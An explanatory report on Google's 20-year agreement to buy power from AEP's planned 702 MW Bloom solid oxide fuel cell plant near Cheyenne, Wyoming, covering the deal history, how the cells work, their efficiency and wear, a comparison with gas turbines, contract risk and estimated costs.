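# Google's 20-year agreement to buy 702 MW of fuel-cell power in Wyoming

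## What was agreed, and between whom

Google has agreed to buy the electricity from a planned 702-megawatt power station near Cheyenne, Wyoming, for 20 years. It would use the electricity for a data center campus that it plans south of the city. The Cheyenne plant would use solid oxide fuel cells, ceramic devices that turn natural gas and air into electricity through a high-temperature chemical reaction, without burning the gas. American Electric Power (AEP), a utility based in Columbus, Ohio, leads the project and named Google as the customer on 14 October 2026.

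Companies have used fuel cells to power buildings for years, though rarely at this size. In November 2024, AEP first agreed to buy up to a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of fuel cells from Bloom Energy, a manufacturer in San Jose, California. Utility Dive reported that the full order would nearly double the capacity Bloom had deployed until then. The Cheyenne plant alone would equal more than half of what Bloom had deployed before that order.

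### The parties

Google's contract is with Cheyenne Fuel Cell, LLC, which exists to develop the plant. AEP owns 92 percent of the company, and funds advised by the investment firm Basalt Infrastructure Partners own the other 8 percent, according to Williams (2026), in *AEP to Invest $4B in 702 MW Bloom Energy Fuel Cell Plant*. The contract is a long-term power purchase agreement, under which Google will buy the plant's electricity on set terms but will not own the plant.

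Bloom makes the fuel cells and sells them to AEP's side, which sells the electricity to Google. Google is not buying fuel cells in this deal, though headlines that pair it with Bloom can give that impression because they leave out the company in between. If the electricity fails to arrive, Google's contract is with the seller of the power, and that seller would take up any equipment faults with Bloom.

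AEP is also working outside its usual territory. When AEP (2024) announced the original fuel-cell agreement, its utilities served 5.6 million customers in 11 states, not including Wyoming. State commissions approve the rates AEP charges in those states, but in Wyoming it is acting through what it calls in its filings an "unregulated subsidiary", which negotiates a price with one large customer.

In Ohio, AEP took the regulated route with the same kind of equipment. Its utility there signed two contracts in 2025 for about 98 MW of electricity service from fuel cells, according to AEP's report for the second quarter of 2026. The state's utilities commission approved the contracts that May, but an opponent appealed to the Supreme Court of Ohio, arguing that the approval was unlawful, anti-competitive and discriminatory. The approvals did not become final until the appeals ended in June 2026.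 The Cheyenne plant is about seven times as large as the two Ohio contracts combined.

Black Hills Corporation, a utility group often mentioned in accounts of the deal, is to supply the same campus with grid service and other generation under a separate agreement with Google. It has no share in the fuel-cell plant.

### From an option to a named buyer

The deal took almost two years to become public. On 14 November 2024, AEP announced that it could secure up to 1 GW of Bloom's fuel cells. Bloom Energy (2024) announced the same day that AEP had placed a firm order for 100 MW. AEP had the option, but no obligation, to buy the other 900 MW.

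AEP's chief executive, Bill Fehrman, presented the fuel cells as a way to serve data centers "in our regulated footprint" while the company built out the grid there. Wyoming was not yet part of the plan. Utility Dive reported that analysts at Jefferies, an investment bank, doubted AEP would buy the full gigawatt, while those at Morningstar, a research firm, thought the agreement could transform Bloom's business.

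On 4 January 2026, an AEP subsidiary signed two contracts. In the first, it used "a substantial portion" of its option to buy fuel cells, for about $2.65 billion, to build a power plant near Cheyenne. In the second, an unnamed customer agreed to take all the plant's output for 20 years. AEP disclosed the contracts four days later in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice that US listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) when something important happens between their regular reports. AEP described the customer only as a third party with a "high investment grade" credit rating.

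AEP called the contract to buy the equipment unconditional, but the contract to sell the electricity depended on "certain conditions", which AEP did not specify and expected to be met by the second quarter of 2026. They were not met by then. In June the two sides agreed to a later deadline, which AEP gave as December 2026 in its second-quarter report.

Some coverage overstated the size of AEP's January purchase. Particle.news' *AEP Unit Signs $2.65 Billion Purchase for 900 MW of Bloom Energy* reported that AEP had used its whole option, when AEP had said "a substantial portion" of it. The Reuters report may explain the mistake. Its first sentence correctly gave the "substantial portion", but it later described an option on 900 MW and then said AEP's unit had "exercised that option". AEP gave no megawatt figure in January. If all 702 MW of the Cheyenne plant come out of the 900 MW option,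 AEP has used 78 percent of it and has 198 MW left. That would fit "a substantial portion", and the Jefferies analysts would be right so far. But the 78 percent and 198 MW are calculated from the October figure, and AEP has not confirmed them.

On Wednesday, 14 October 2026, AEP revealed that Google was the buyer, put the plant's size at 702 MW and said it would invest about $4 billion (dpa-AFX, *American Electric Power To Build $4 Bln Google Fuel Cell Project*, 2026). In a separate deal that made news the same week, AEP agreed to buy up to 1.6 GW of linear generators, which also make power on site, from the Californian company Mainspring Energy over eight years (Howland, *AEP in deal to buy up to 1.6 GW of Mainspring linear*, 2026).

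Three weeks later, on 5 November, Google announced its first data center in Wyoming, a $17 billion investment, in *Investing in Wyoming's infrastructure, energy and workforce* (Walter, 2026). That sum is not the price of the electricity. According to Telecompaper's *Google plans first data centre in Wyoming with carbon capture system*, Google also announced that AEP is to build a 702 MW fuel cell plant for the site. The buyer and the seller have now both publicly given the same size for the project.

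### Is the October agreement the January contract?

The January equipment purchase and the October news almost certainly concern the same project. Both times, AEP described a solid oxide fuel cell plant near Cheyenne with a single customer signed up for 20 years. Holloway (2026), in *AEP to invest $4bn in Wyoming fuel cell project for Google*, also treats the October news as building on the January purchase.

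The size of the Bloom agreement also suggests that Google is the unnamed customer. The fuel cells for Google's plant come under the 2024 agreement for up to 1 GW, according to ServerNews' *Google заключила 20-летний договор на закупку 702 МВт энергии топливных элементов Bloom* (2026), a Russian trade report. If AEP had planned two plants near Cheyenne, one for Google and one for the unnamed customer, Google's would take 702 MW of the 900 MW option. That would leave at most 198 MW for the other plant, too little to call a substantial portion of the option.

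Whether it is also the same *contract* is harder to say. The January customer had agreed to take 100 percent of the output, so a second sale of the same electricity could not sit beside the first. That leaves three possibilities:

- Google was the unnamed customer all along, and AEP simply named it in October.
- Google was the customer, but the two sides rewrote the January contract before announcing it.
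- Google took the place of some other customer under a new contract.

The first reading is the simplest. The second is also quite possible, since the parties had already changed the deadline once, in June. The record does not support the third, but does not strictly exclude it. AEP did not name Google in the January filing or the second-quarter report, and ServerNews and Williams do not say when Google signed in their accounts of the October announcement. The one visible difference between the two disclosures is that AEP wrote only of its own subsidiary in January, while the Basalt-advised funds held their 8 percent by October. The addition of a part-owner on the seller's side does not necessarily mean that there was a new contract with the buyer.

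Almost everything public about the terms of the sale, including what AEP receives if the conditions fail, comes from filings AEP made before it named Google. One can reasonably infer that these are the terms of Google's agreement, but the record does not confirm it.

### Megawatts and megawatt-hours

The 702 MW figure is a rate, describing how fast a plant can deliver energy at a given moment. A megawatt is a thousand kilowatts, about what a thousand small electric heaters draw at once. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is an amount of energy, equal to what one megawatt delivers in an hour. Reports on power deals often confuse the two. The ServerNews headline, translated into English, describes Google as buying "702 MW of energy". Google is actually buying the energy that a 702 MW plant can make over 20 years.

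How much energy that is depends on how many hours the plant runs. A year has 8,760 hours, so at full output without a break:

702 MW × 8,760 hours = 6,149,520 MWh, or about 6.15 million MWh a year.

No plant manages that. Equipment needs maintenance and parts fail. A more realistic figure assumes 95 percent availability, which here means that the plant delivers 95 percent of what it could make in a perfect year:

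6.15 million MWh × 0.95 = 5.84 million MWh a year.

The missing 5 percent is equivalent to shutting down the whole plant for 438 hours a year, or about 18 days, though a plant built from many separate units would more likely lose a few at a time. The 95 percent is an assumption made for the calculation, not a figure from AEP or Google. Each percentage point is worth about 61,000 MWh a year, so at 90 percent the output would drop to 5.53 million MWh. The later calculations of fuel, cost and carbon dioxide all use 5.84 million MWh a year. Over 20 years that comes to about 117 million MWh, if the plant keeps its full capacity throughout.

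The 702 MW figure is the capacity of the power plant, not the data center. ServerNews puts the planned campus at 2,700 MW, so the fuel cells would cover about a quarter of its power. The rest has to come from other suppliers.

### Where the project stands

AEP plans to start construction in 2026 and have the plant at full capacity by the end of 2028, ServerNews reported. AEP has not said publicly when the 20-year term begins. If it begins when the plant reaches full capacity, Google would buy power from Cheyenne until about the end of 2048.

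It is unclear whether construction has begun. Williams, writing for a small trade site the day after the announcement, noted that AEP had not confirmed a groundbreaking and still had to finish the engineering and secure the financing. He also listed approvals the plant would need, including those for its site, air emissions and pipeline connections. In its own announcement in November, Google still wrote that AEP "will build" the plant. AEP meant to begin construction in 2026, but no report of a start had appeared by early December.

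The December deadline for the conditions on the power sale falls in those same weeks. AEP has announced the buyer but has not announced that the conditions are met. If the October agreement is the January contract unchanged, AEP's commitment to buy the fuel cells from Bloom is still the firmest part of the project, because it holds even if the electricity sale falls through.

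## How a solid oxide fuel cell turns natural gas into electricity

The fuel cells AEP has committed to buy are more like batteries than engines. Batteries and fuel cells both make current through a chemical reaction. A battery runs down as it uses up the chemicals sealed inside it, but fuel and air flow continuously into a fuel cell, so it can run until the supply stops or its materials wear out.

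The core of a solid oxide fuel cell is a thin ceramic sheet, the electrolyte, with a coating on each face. Natural gas flows past one coating, the anode, and air flows past the other, the cathode. The New Mexico Environment Department's *Statement of Basis* (2026) describes Bloom's version in detail. It is a draft review of a much larger Bloom plant that would power a data center in that state.

### From gas to current

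Pipeline gas contains traces of sulfur, which must be removed first because sulfur sticks to the catalyst in the anode and blocks the reactions there. In the New Mexico design, the gas passes through pairs of vessels filled with absorbent. The second vessel catches sulfur that gets through the first, and the operator replaces the absorbent about every two years. The New Mexico Environment Department's draft *New Source Review Permit* (2026) for the same plant would limit the incoming gas to 0.75 grains of sulfur per 100 cubic feet, or about 17 milligrams per cubic metre.

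The cleaned gas, which is mostly methane (CH₄), then meets steam at the hot anode. The two react to give carbon monoxide and hydrogen, a step that chemists call steam reforming:

CH₄ + H₂O → CO + 3H₂

Reforming absorbs heat. Hydrogen producers usually run it in a separate furnace, but in Bloom's cells it happens at the anode, where the other reactions supply the heat.

On the air side, oxygen molecules pick up electrons at the cathode and become oxide ions, which are oxygen atoms with two extra electrons each:

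O₂ + 4e⁻ → 2O²⁻

The ceramic lets these ions through and blocks almost everything else, including electrons and the nitrogen in the air. The ions cross because the fuel on the far side keeps consuming oxygen. At the anode they combine with the hydrogen and carbon monoxide and give up their extra electrons:

H₂ + O²⁻ → H₂O + 2e⁻

CO + O²⁻ → CO₂ + 2e⁻

The electrons cannot return through the ceramic. Their only way back to the cathode is through an outside circuit, and that flow is the electricity. Each molecule of methane frees eight electrons, as Panati, in *On-Site Power Using Solid Oxide Fuel Cells*, sets out in a talk on behalf of Bloom, where Panati is vice president of product strategy. Added together, the steps come to:

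CH₄ + 2O₂ → CO₂ + 2H₂O

The overall reaction in a fuel cell is the same as in a gas flame, so every carbon atom that enters as methane and reacts fully leaves as CO₂. A fuel cell can emit less CO₂ per kilowatt-hour only by getting more electricity out of the same gas. The ceramic keeps nitrogen out of the fuel side, so the CO₂ leaves in a much more concentrated stream than it does from a turbine, which makes it easier to capture.

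New Mexico's regulators class Bloom's units as "stationary combustion equipment" because the state's rule covers any fixed device that oxidizes fuel, even one described as working "without combustion".

The process needs high temperatures because the ceramic conducts oxide ions well only when hot. The New Mexico Environment Department gives a range of 700 to 900 °C, and Bloom's cells run above 800 °C, according to a catalogue entry at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research center. Once running, the cells make enough heat and steam to sustain the reforming. The heat also ages the materials. A cold unit takes hours to warm up, so operators prefer to leave fuel cells running.

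### From one cell to 702 MW

A single cell produces about a volt at most, so Bloom joins cells into stacks, and stacks into power modules that each contain hundreds of cells. Each module produces about 65 kW, according to Panati. Five modules make 325 kW, the rating of the Energy Server 6.5 in the current data sheet from Bloom Energy (2026). An Energy Server is a row of outdoor cabinets about 9 metres long and 1.3 metres deep, weighing 13 tonnes. It holds the power modules, equipment that prepares the fuel, and converters that turn the cells' direct current into alternating current.

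Dividing the plant's capacity by the size of one server gives a whole number:

702 MW ÷ 0.325 MW = 2,160 servers

Bloom groups ten servers into a "stamp" and eight stamps into a power block. Panati labels the block 25 MW, though eight stamps of 3.25 MW come to 26 MW. Twenty-seven 26 MW blocks would total 702 MW, so the plant may consist of 27 standard blocks.

AEP is buying mostly Energy Server 6.5 units, plus 72 MW of the older Energy Server 5, according to measuredai, a newsletter on AI infrastructure that has gone through the Cheyenne permits. Bloom Energy's *Energy Server 5* (2016), a data sheet for one version of the older model, lists its output as 200 kW. If AEP's older units are that size, the plant would have about 2,300 servers. The total would be a little over 2,000 whether or not they are.

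At five power modules per server, 2,160 servers would hold 10,800 modules. A drawing in the product brochure from Bloom Energy (2025) shows six module cabinets per server, which would raise the total to nearly 13,000. The plant would contain well over a million individual cells. The New Mexico plant needs about 95 pairs of sulfur vessels for 2,462 MW. At the same ratio, Cheyenne would need about 27 pairs, or one pair for each power block.

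The three fuel-cell yards cover 86.8 acres, according to measuredai, or about 8 MW per acre. When Bloom Energy announced the AEP order in 2024, it advertised 100 MW per acre, which would fit the whole plant on seven acres. The fuel-cell cabinets alone would cover a little over six acres, but the yards also have to fit transformers, gas equipment and access for maintenance, and the air permit allows up to 900 MW of fuel cells.

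### Efficiency, heat rate and fuel use

Electrical efficiency is the electricity a machine delivers divided by the energy in the fuel it takes in. Power engineers often quote the inverse, called the heat rate, which is the fuel energy needed to deliver one kilowatt-hour (kWh). In the US, they measure that energy in British thermal units (Btu). One Btu is roughly the heat needed to warm a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit. A 100% efficient machine would have a heat rate of 3,412 Btu per kWh.

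A fuel cell's stated efficiency depends on which of two measures of the fuel's energy the maker uses. Oxidizing methane makes water vapor, which releases heat if it condenses. The higher heating value (HHV) includes that heat, and the lower heating value (LHV) leaves it out. For natural gas, the HHV is about 11 percent larger, so the same fuel cell has a higher stated efficiency when the maker uses the LHV.

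Bloom Energy's data sheet gives an efficiency of 65 to 53 percent based on the lower heating value, and a heat rate of 5,811 to 7,127 Btu per kWh based on the higher heating value. Both ranges describe the same performance. The heat rate is equivalent to an efficiency of 59 to 48 percent on the higher heating value, which is how US buyers usually pay for gas.

The range is wide because the cells lose efficiency as they age. The top figure has a test behind it: the data sheet from Bloom Energy (2023) cites a standard performance test of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for the 65 percent. For a plant that is to run for 20 years, though, the average matters more, and the 2025 brochure gives an average lifetime efficiency of 54 percent. Converted to a heat rate on the higher heating value, that is:

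3,412 ÷ 0.54 × 1.107 ≈ 7,000 Btu per kWh

The later calculations of fuel, cost and carbon dioxide all use a heat rate of 7,000 Btu per kWh (HHV). As a rough check, the carbon dioxide and electricity totals in the New Mexico draft permit imply almost exactly 7,000, while its annual cap on gas implies about 6,600 for gas of typical energy content. Both are planning figures for an unbuilt plant, so they reflect what engineers expect of the equipment and cannot confirm how it performs. The older units at Cheyenne should not change the estimate, because Bloom's 2016 and 2026 data sheets give the same heat-rate range, even though its servers have become bigger.

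At full output, the plant would need:

702,000 kW × 7,000 Btu per kWh = 4.914 billion Btu an hour

At 95 percent availability, the fuel cells would generate 5.84 million MWh a year and use about 40.9 trillion Btu of natural gas. The energy company Tallgrass is building a branch pipeline to the site that can carry 419,000 million Btu a day, according to measuredai. At full output, the fuel cells would use about 118,000 million Btu a day, or 28 percent of the pipeline's capacity.

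### How fast the cells wear out

A fuel cell ages because years at high temperature slowly change the materials in its electrodes and at the joints between its layers, even though it has no pistons or blades to wear down. As its electrical resistance rises, its voltage drops and it needs more gas for each kilowatt-hour.

Bloom's figures allow a rough estimate of how much more gas an aging module uses. Panati puts efficiency at 60 percent when the equipment is new, lower than the data sheet's 65 percent, and at 54 percent on average over its life. If the decline is steady, a module would end its life at about 48 percent efficiency, using about a quarter more gas per kilowatt-hour than when it was new. AEP plans to bring the whole plant into service by the end of 2028, so most of its modules would be close in age. Unless the operator staggers replacements, the plant's gas use would rise as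 the modules age and fall with each round of replacements.

Those replacements are routine. The New Mexico Environment Department describes swapping power modules about once every five years while the system stays hot. On that schedule, a plant running for 20 years would need to replace its modules three times, though the cabinets and wiring may last for the whole contract. With 10,800 modules, that would average 1,620 replacements a year, or between four and five a day.

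The five-year interval is partly a forecast. Panati shows average module life rising from 1.9 years in the first generation, which Bloom installed from 2008 to 2011, to more than five years in the sixth. Bloom began installing sixth-generation modules in 2024, so none has yet run for five years in the field.

Field data are less flattering. Hunterbrook's *Do Bloom’s Fuel Cells Work as Claimed?* compared Bloom's benchmarks with operating records from several states and with the plants' own reports to the federal government:

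- In New York, all 37 systems fell below Bloom's efficiency benchmark, at a median of 20 months. Only one was losing efficiency slowly enough to be on course to stay above it for five years.
- In California, 231 projects had usable fuel data. In 105 of them, efficiency dipped in one or more months under the threshold that, in a 2025 contract, obliges Bloom to fix the equipment or supply a new system.
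- In federal filings, which covered 126 plants in nine states, 44 plants were below the guaranteed level on their cumulative efficiency since they started.

Hunterbrook is a news outlet with an affiliated investment fund that can trade on its reporting, so it may have a financial interest in how readers react to these findings. The three results are also not equally strong evidence. One bad month in California could come from a repair or a period of low output. The New York result depends on what the benchmark measures. If it is a lifetime average, any module that declines steadily will drop below it halfway through its life, which is 30 months for a five-year module. Dropping below it at 20 months would still be early, but much less alarming than breaking down at that age.

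The federal figures are harder to dismiss because they use cumulative efficiency, the measure Bloom usually prefers, and 35 percent of the plants fell short of the guaranteed level. Many of these plants presumably use older equipment than Cheyenne would, and newer modules may do better. Still, 7,000 Btu per kWh already assumes that the cells reach Bloom's stated average, and the field record gives more reason to expect a higher number than a lower one.

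Bloom guarantees its servers' output and efficiency. According to Bloom Energy's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its 2025 accounts, it calculates a shortfall by multiplying the missing electricity, or the extra gas a system uses, by a rate in the contract. Its service contracts run from 5 to 20 years, and customers can end them annually, according to Bloom Energy's *Q4 2025 Financial Results*. The protection such terms would give AEP or Google depends on who pays under the Cheyenne contracts.

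### Compared with gas turbines

Power plants usually make electricity from natural gas by burning it in a turbine, a machine related to a jet engine. In a simple-cycle plant, the hot exhaust escapes after turning the turbine. A combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust to boil water, and the steam drives a second turbine, so the plant gets more electricity from the same fuel.

In the talk, Panati compares Bloom's fuel cells with simple-cycle turbines and piston engines, giving their efficiency as 37 to 40 percent, but leaves out combined-cycle plants, the strongest competitor. New combined-cycle plants generally reach about 60 percent, and the best do somewhat better, so omitting them makes the fuel cells look better by comparison. Tallgrass is building two combined-cycle units next to the Cheyenne project.

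| Equipment | Efficiency (LHV) | Heat rate (HHV, Btu per kWh) | Gas for 702 MW (billion Btu an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel cells, best data-sheet figure | 65% | 5,811 | 4.1 |
| Fuel cells when new (Panati) | 60% | about 6,300 | 4.4 |
| Fuel cells, lifetime average | 54% | about 7,000 | 4.9 |
| New combined-cycle plant, typical | about 60% | about 6,300 | 4.4 |
| Simple-cycle turbine | 37–40% | 9,400–10,200 | 6.6–7.2 |

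Over their lifetime, the fuel cells would use about 11 percent more gas than a good combined-cycle plant and 26 to 31 percent less than simple-cycle turbines. Turbines also lose some efficiency with age, so the gap with combined cycle may be a little smaller in practice. Whether the Cheyenne plant would save gas therefore depends on what it would replace.

**Altitude.** Turbines produce less power in thin air because they take in less air with each turn. According to measuredai, the two combined-cycle units are rated at a total of 1.33 GW under standard conditions but can deliver only 1.16 GW at Cheyenne. The site's elevation of about 6,200 feet and its weather account for the 12.7 percent loss. Panati presents fuel cells as much less sensitive to altitude, which is plausible because blowers can push more air through them. However, the altitude scale in Panati's talk ends at 5,000 feet, well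 below the site's elevation.

The fuel cells' clearest advantage is their low emissions of nitrogen oxides, pollutants that form when a hot flame makes the nitrogen and oxygen in air combine. Bloom Energy lists emissions of 0.003 pounds per MWh. The New Mexico draft permit would allow a plant more than three times the size of Cheyenne's to emit 37.2 tons a year, with no pollution-control equipment. At the same rate, the Cheyenne plant would emit about 10 tons a year. Turbine owners can remove most of their nitrogen oxides with catalysts, but they need extra equipment and usually a supply of ammonia. The difference matters at this site because computer modeling for the turbines' air permit put short-term nitrogen dioxide at 99.7 percent of the legal limit, according to measuredai.

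The fuel cells emit low levels of other pollutants. The Oak Ridge catalogue describes Bloom's servers as emitting no particulate matter, but the New Mexico draft permit allows the whole 2,462 MW plant to emit up to 75.4 tons of it and 161 tons of carbon monoxide a year. Actual emissions could be lower.

**Water.** Bloom's data sheet lists no water use in normal operation, because the cells recycle the steam they make. Panati puts water use at about one gallon per MWh, which would be nearly 6 million gallons a year at Cheyenne. The advantage over turbines depends heavily on how the turbines are cooled. A simple-cycle turbine can also run on little water, because it has no steam to condense. A combined-cycle plant with evaporative cooling typically needs hundreds of gallons per MWh, though its owner can choose air cooling and lose some output.

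Panati shows Bloom's fuel cells holding their efficiency better than a turbine as output falls. The comparison comes from the manufacturer and is consistent with the physics. A turbine must keep compressing air even when demand is low, so its efficiency drops at part load. In a fuel cell, a smaller current reduces losses to electrical resistance, which offsets some of the heat the unit keeps losing.

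AI training can spread one calculation over thousands of chips that work and pause together, so a data center's power demand may rise or fall sharply within seconds. Panati argues that fuel cells can follow these swings faster than turbines because they make electricity in one step, while a turbine has to compress air, burn fuel and turn a generator.

The reaction is fast, but the fuel flow adjusts more slowly, and a cell that delivers more current than its fuel supply supports can damage its anode. Bloom's design adds supercapacitors, which store a small amount of electricity and release it almost instantly. A turbine gets some of the same help from its heavy spinning rotor, which a fuel cell lacks.

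Bloom tested its system on a customer's AI load that ran at 90 percent for 45 seconds and then at 10 percent for 9 seconds. Average demand over that cycle is about 77 percent. If the fuel cells held steady at the average, the storage would have to absorb the surplus during each 9-second dip and return it afterwards. The surplus is equal to 6 seconds of full output:

9 seconds × (76.7% − 10%) ≈ 6 seconds

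For the Cheyenne plant, that would be about 1.2 MWh, a small amount of energy that would have to move very quickly. The problem therefore seems manageable, but this estimate doesn't show whether more than 2,000 servers can respond together. AEP has not said whether its order includes the supercapacitors. The campus would also have its own batteries.

### Could the plant run on hydrogen?

Sellers often call equipment like this "hydrogen-ready", which is fair in one sense. The cell already uses hydrogen, which it makes from methane, and if it ran on pure hydrogen, its exhaust would contain water and no carbon dioxide. Bloom Energy said in its 2024 announcement of the AEP order that its fuel cells can run on 100 percent hydrogen or any blend with natural gas.

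Bloom Energy's 2023 data sheet listed natural gas, biogas and blended hydrogen as fuels. The 2026 sheet still describes the platform as able to use hydrogen, but its specifications list only natural gas, with a note to contact Bloom about other options. The standard Energy Server 6.5 therefore runs on natural gas, though Bloom may be able to adapt it for other fuels.

Switching to hydrogen would require changes inside the servers. Reforming methane absorbs heat, which helps cool the cells. Hydrogen needs no reforming, so the system would have to remove that heat another way, most likely by blowing more air through the cells. The equipment that prepares the fuel would also change. The modules are replaced every five years, which would be a natural time to do the work.

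Finding the hydrogen would be much harder. At the same heat rate, generating 702 MW would take about 37 tonnes of hydrogen an hour, or nearly 900 tonnes a day. Hydrogen holds about a third as much energy as natural gas in the same volume, so the pipes would have to carry roughly three times as much gas by volume. Making that much hydrogen by splitting water, at a typical 50 kWh per kilogram, would take about 1,800 MW of electricity around the clock, more than twice the 702 MW the plant would produce.

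No public plan for Cheyenne includes a hydrogen supply or a date for switching fuels. According to Telecompaper, Google's announcement of the data center describes a plant that turns natural gas into electricity, with a carbon capture system. This suggests that the plan is not to use pure hydrogen, because fuel cells running on it would produce no carbon dioxide to capture.

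## Who pays, and who carries the risk, under the 20-year contract

Neither AEP nor Google has published the contract or the price of the electricity, but AEP has described some of the terms to its investors. Those terms show fairly clearly who takes the risk that the project stalls or that Google needs less power than expected, but much less clearly who pays if gas becomes expensive or the fuel cells wear out early.

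### What kind of contract it is

Buyers often sign power purchase agreements before construction starts, and the promise of steady income helps the seller finance the plant. In the simplest agreements, the seller builds and runs the plant, buys any fuel and charges for each megawatt-hour it delivers.

AEP negotiated the Cheyenne price with one customer. Most businesses instead pay a regulated tariff, a published list of prices that a state commission approves. Customers of the same type pay the same rates, which the commission sets so that the utility can recover its approved costs and earn a permitted profit.

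In a contract for differences, the buyer and seller exchange money but no electricity. They agree on a price, say $60 per MWh, and compare it with the market price. If the market price is $45, the buyer pays the seller $15 for each MWh, and if it is $75, the seller pays the buyer $15. The buyer still gets its power from a local supplier. Technology companies have signed many such contracts with distant wind and solar farms.

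Under a tolling contract, the buyer supplies the fuel, owns the electricity and pays the plant's owner a fee for converting one into the other. The buyer gains or loses when the gas price moves, while the owner has to keep the plant available and efficient.

The Cheyenne terms fit a power purchase agreement best. In its January notice to investors, *Form 8-K* (2026), American Electric Power (AEP) described a 20-year "offtake arrangement" for all of the plant's output. The plant would physically supply the campus, which rules out a purely financial contract. Tolling is harder to rule out because AEP has not said who buys the gas. Many power purchase agreements for gas plants pass the fuel cost on to the buyer, which leaves both sides in nearly the same position as under a tolling contract.

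### Paying for unused power

*Google Is Spending $17 Billion on a Wyoming Data Center* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the sale is take-or-pay, so Google pays whether or not it uses the power. AEP's utilities use similar terms with other large customers. Bill Fehrman, AEP's chief executive, referred to these customers' "take-or-pay electric service agreements" on a July call with analysts (*AEP (AEP) Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, The Motley Fool, 2026).

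A month in which the campus needs only half the output shows what this means. At 95 percent availability, the plant could deliver in 30 days:

702 MW × 720 hours × 0.95 ≈ 480,000 MWh

Suppose the price were $90 per MWh, an invented figure close to the cost estimate below. Google would owe $43.2 million for the whole month's output even if it used only 240,000 MWh, in which case each megawatt-hour it used would in effect cost $180. If it paid only for the power it took, it would owe $21.6 million, and the plant's owners would have to make their loan payments from half the income.

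The bill could fall if Google pays for fuel separately. At half output, the plant would use roughly half the gas. With gas at $3 per million Btu, that would save about $5 million and bring the bill to about $38 million.

Take-or-pay normally applies only to power the plant is ready to deliver. If half the fuel cells were broken, Google would not have to pay for the missing half under a typical contract.

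When Google announced the data center in November, it promised to pay for all the power used there, Ehsan reported. The take-or-pay term also requires Google to pay for power it does not use.

### If the project does not go ahead

In January, AEP made an unconditional purchase of $2.65 billion of fuel cells, but its sale of the electricity was still subject to conditions. If those conditions failed, AEP could have been left with the equipment and no customer, though it told investors that it would in that case be "financially compensated for all capital and costs incurred".

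AEP did not say who would pay the compensation. It would probably be the customer, because AEP mentioned the compensation when describing the sale. AEP referred to compensation for its spending but did not mention the profit it would have made over 20 years.

The first deadline was 30 June. Fehrman said the customer asked for more time, and that the two sides changed "some key protection terms" so that AEP was "adequately compensated" for the delay. He did not give an amount. He also called December 2026 an "original" milestone that remained in place, so the contract seems to have included a December date from the start. The June amendment probably gave the customer until December to meet the earlier conditions.

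If the Cheyenne site does not advance, the customer can use the fuel cells somewhere else. If the December milestone is missed, or the customer asks for further changes, AEP keeps its financial protections, Fehrman said. Google therefore seems to carry much of the risk of choosing Cheyenne, assuming that it was the customer in January and that these terms still apply. Moving the fuel cells is practical because Bloom delivers them as factory-built cabinets, which are much easier to move than a half-built turbine plant.

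### Why the plant costs more than the fuel cells

American Electric Power (AEP) put its January purchase of fuel cells at about $2.65 billion. In the *AEP Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, the company said the fuel cells would be "part of a generation facility". In October, AEP put the whole project at about $4 billion, which covers generation equipment, engineering, construction and infrastructure, according to Williams.

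That leaves about $1.35 billion, a third of the total, for everything except the fuel cells. That money would have to cover foundations, transformers, gas piping and labor, and probably interest during construction. AEP has not published a breakdown. If the January order covered all 702 MW, the fuel cells cost about $3,800 per kilowatt of capacity and the rest of the plant about $1,900. If the order covered less, part of the $1.35 billion is for more fuel cells.

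It is also unclear whether the $4 billion is the cost of the whole plant or only AEP's share. *AEP Plans $4 Billion Fuel Cell Power Plant for Google* (Patel, 2026) uses the figure for the plant, while *AEP to invest $4bn in 702MW fuel cell project for Google* (Mishra, 2026) describes it as AEP's investment. If it covers only AEP's 92 percent share, the whole plant would cost about $4.35 billion. The estimates here use $4 billion for the whole plant.

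### What the electricity might cost

The contract price is secret, but the construction cost allows a rough estimate of what the owners need to charge.

At $4 billion for 702 MW, the plant costs about $5,700 per kilowatt. Suppose the owners recover that money in 20 equal annual payments, like a mortgage, with an interest rate of 8 percent. The rate stands for the combined return that lenders and shareholders expect. The annual payment is:

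$4 billion × 0.08 ÷ (1 − 1.08⁻²⁰) ≈ $407 million

Dividing by 5.84 million MWh a year gives about $70 per MWh, before fuel, maintenance and tax credits.

At a heat rate of 7,000 Btu per kWh, each megawatt-hour takes 7 million Btu of gas. If gas is $3 per million Btu, fuel costs $21 per MWh, or about $123 million a year. The $3 is a round assumption for Wyoming gas, not a quoted price. At $2, fuel would cost $14 per MWh, and at $4 it would cost $28.

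The interest rate matters more than the gas price within those ranges:

| Interest rate | Construction cost per year | Construction cost per MWh | With gas at $3 | With gas and a 30% tax credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $349 million | $60 | $81 | $63 |
| 8% | $407 million | $70 | $91 | $70 |
| 10% | $470 million | $80 | $101 | $77 |
| 12% | $536 million | $92 | $113 | $85 |

The last column assumes the tax credit covers 30 percent of the full $4 billion, which is optimistic. All the totals exclude maintenance, replacement power modules, pipeline charges, insurance, local taxes and carbon capture. Every $10 per MWh of these costs would add about $58 million a year, so the actual price could be well above these figures.

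A new combined-cycle gas plant would almost certainly be cheaper per megawatt-hour. In 2025, US utilities commonly budgeted $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt to build one. At $2,500, with the same 8 percent interest rate and the same availability, construction would cost about $31 per MWh and gas about $19, or $50 in total. Turbines lose about an eighth of their rated output at Cheyenne's altitude, which would raise the total to about $54. On the same basis, the fuel cells cost $91, or $70 with the full tax credit.

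Turbine plants may have become more expensive since then. Fehrman described generation as a "scarce resource" on the July call, and AEP was reserving turbines for delivery as late as 2035. AEP told analysts that it avoids judging plants by cost per kilowatt because projects differ in too many ways. Even so, a combined-cycle plant at Cheyenne would have to cost about $5,200 per kilowatt to build, twice the 2025 figure, to match the fuel cells' $91. With the credit, the gap is small enough that a further rise in turbine prices could close it.

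### The federal tax credit

An investment tax credit lets the owner of a new plant subtract part of the plant's cost from its federal tax bill. On the July call, Trevor Mihalik, AEP's chief financial officer, said AEP could claim one for the Cheyenne fuel cells only if they were in place and ready to run before 2029. He did not give the credit's size or say which version AEP would claim.

Congress ended an older tax credit for fuel cells that run on natural gas, except for projects that began construction before 2025. Its 2025 tax law then created a 30 percent credit for fuel-cell projects that begin construction after 2025, whatever their emissions. A plant that AEP starts building in 2026 appears to qualify for the newer credit.

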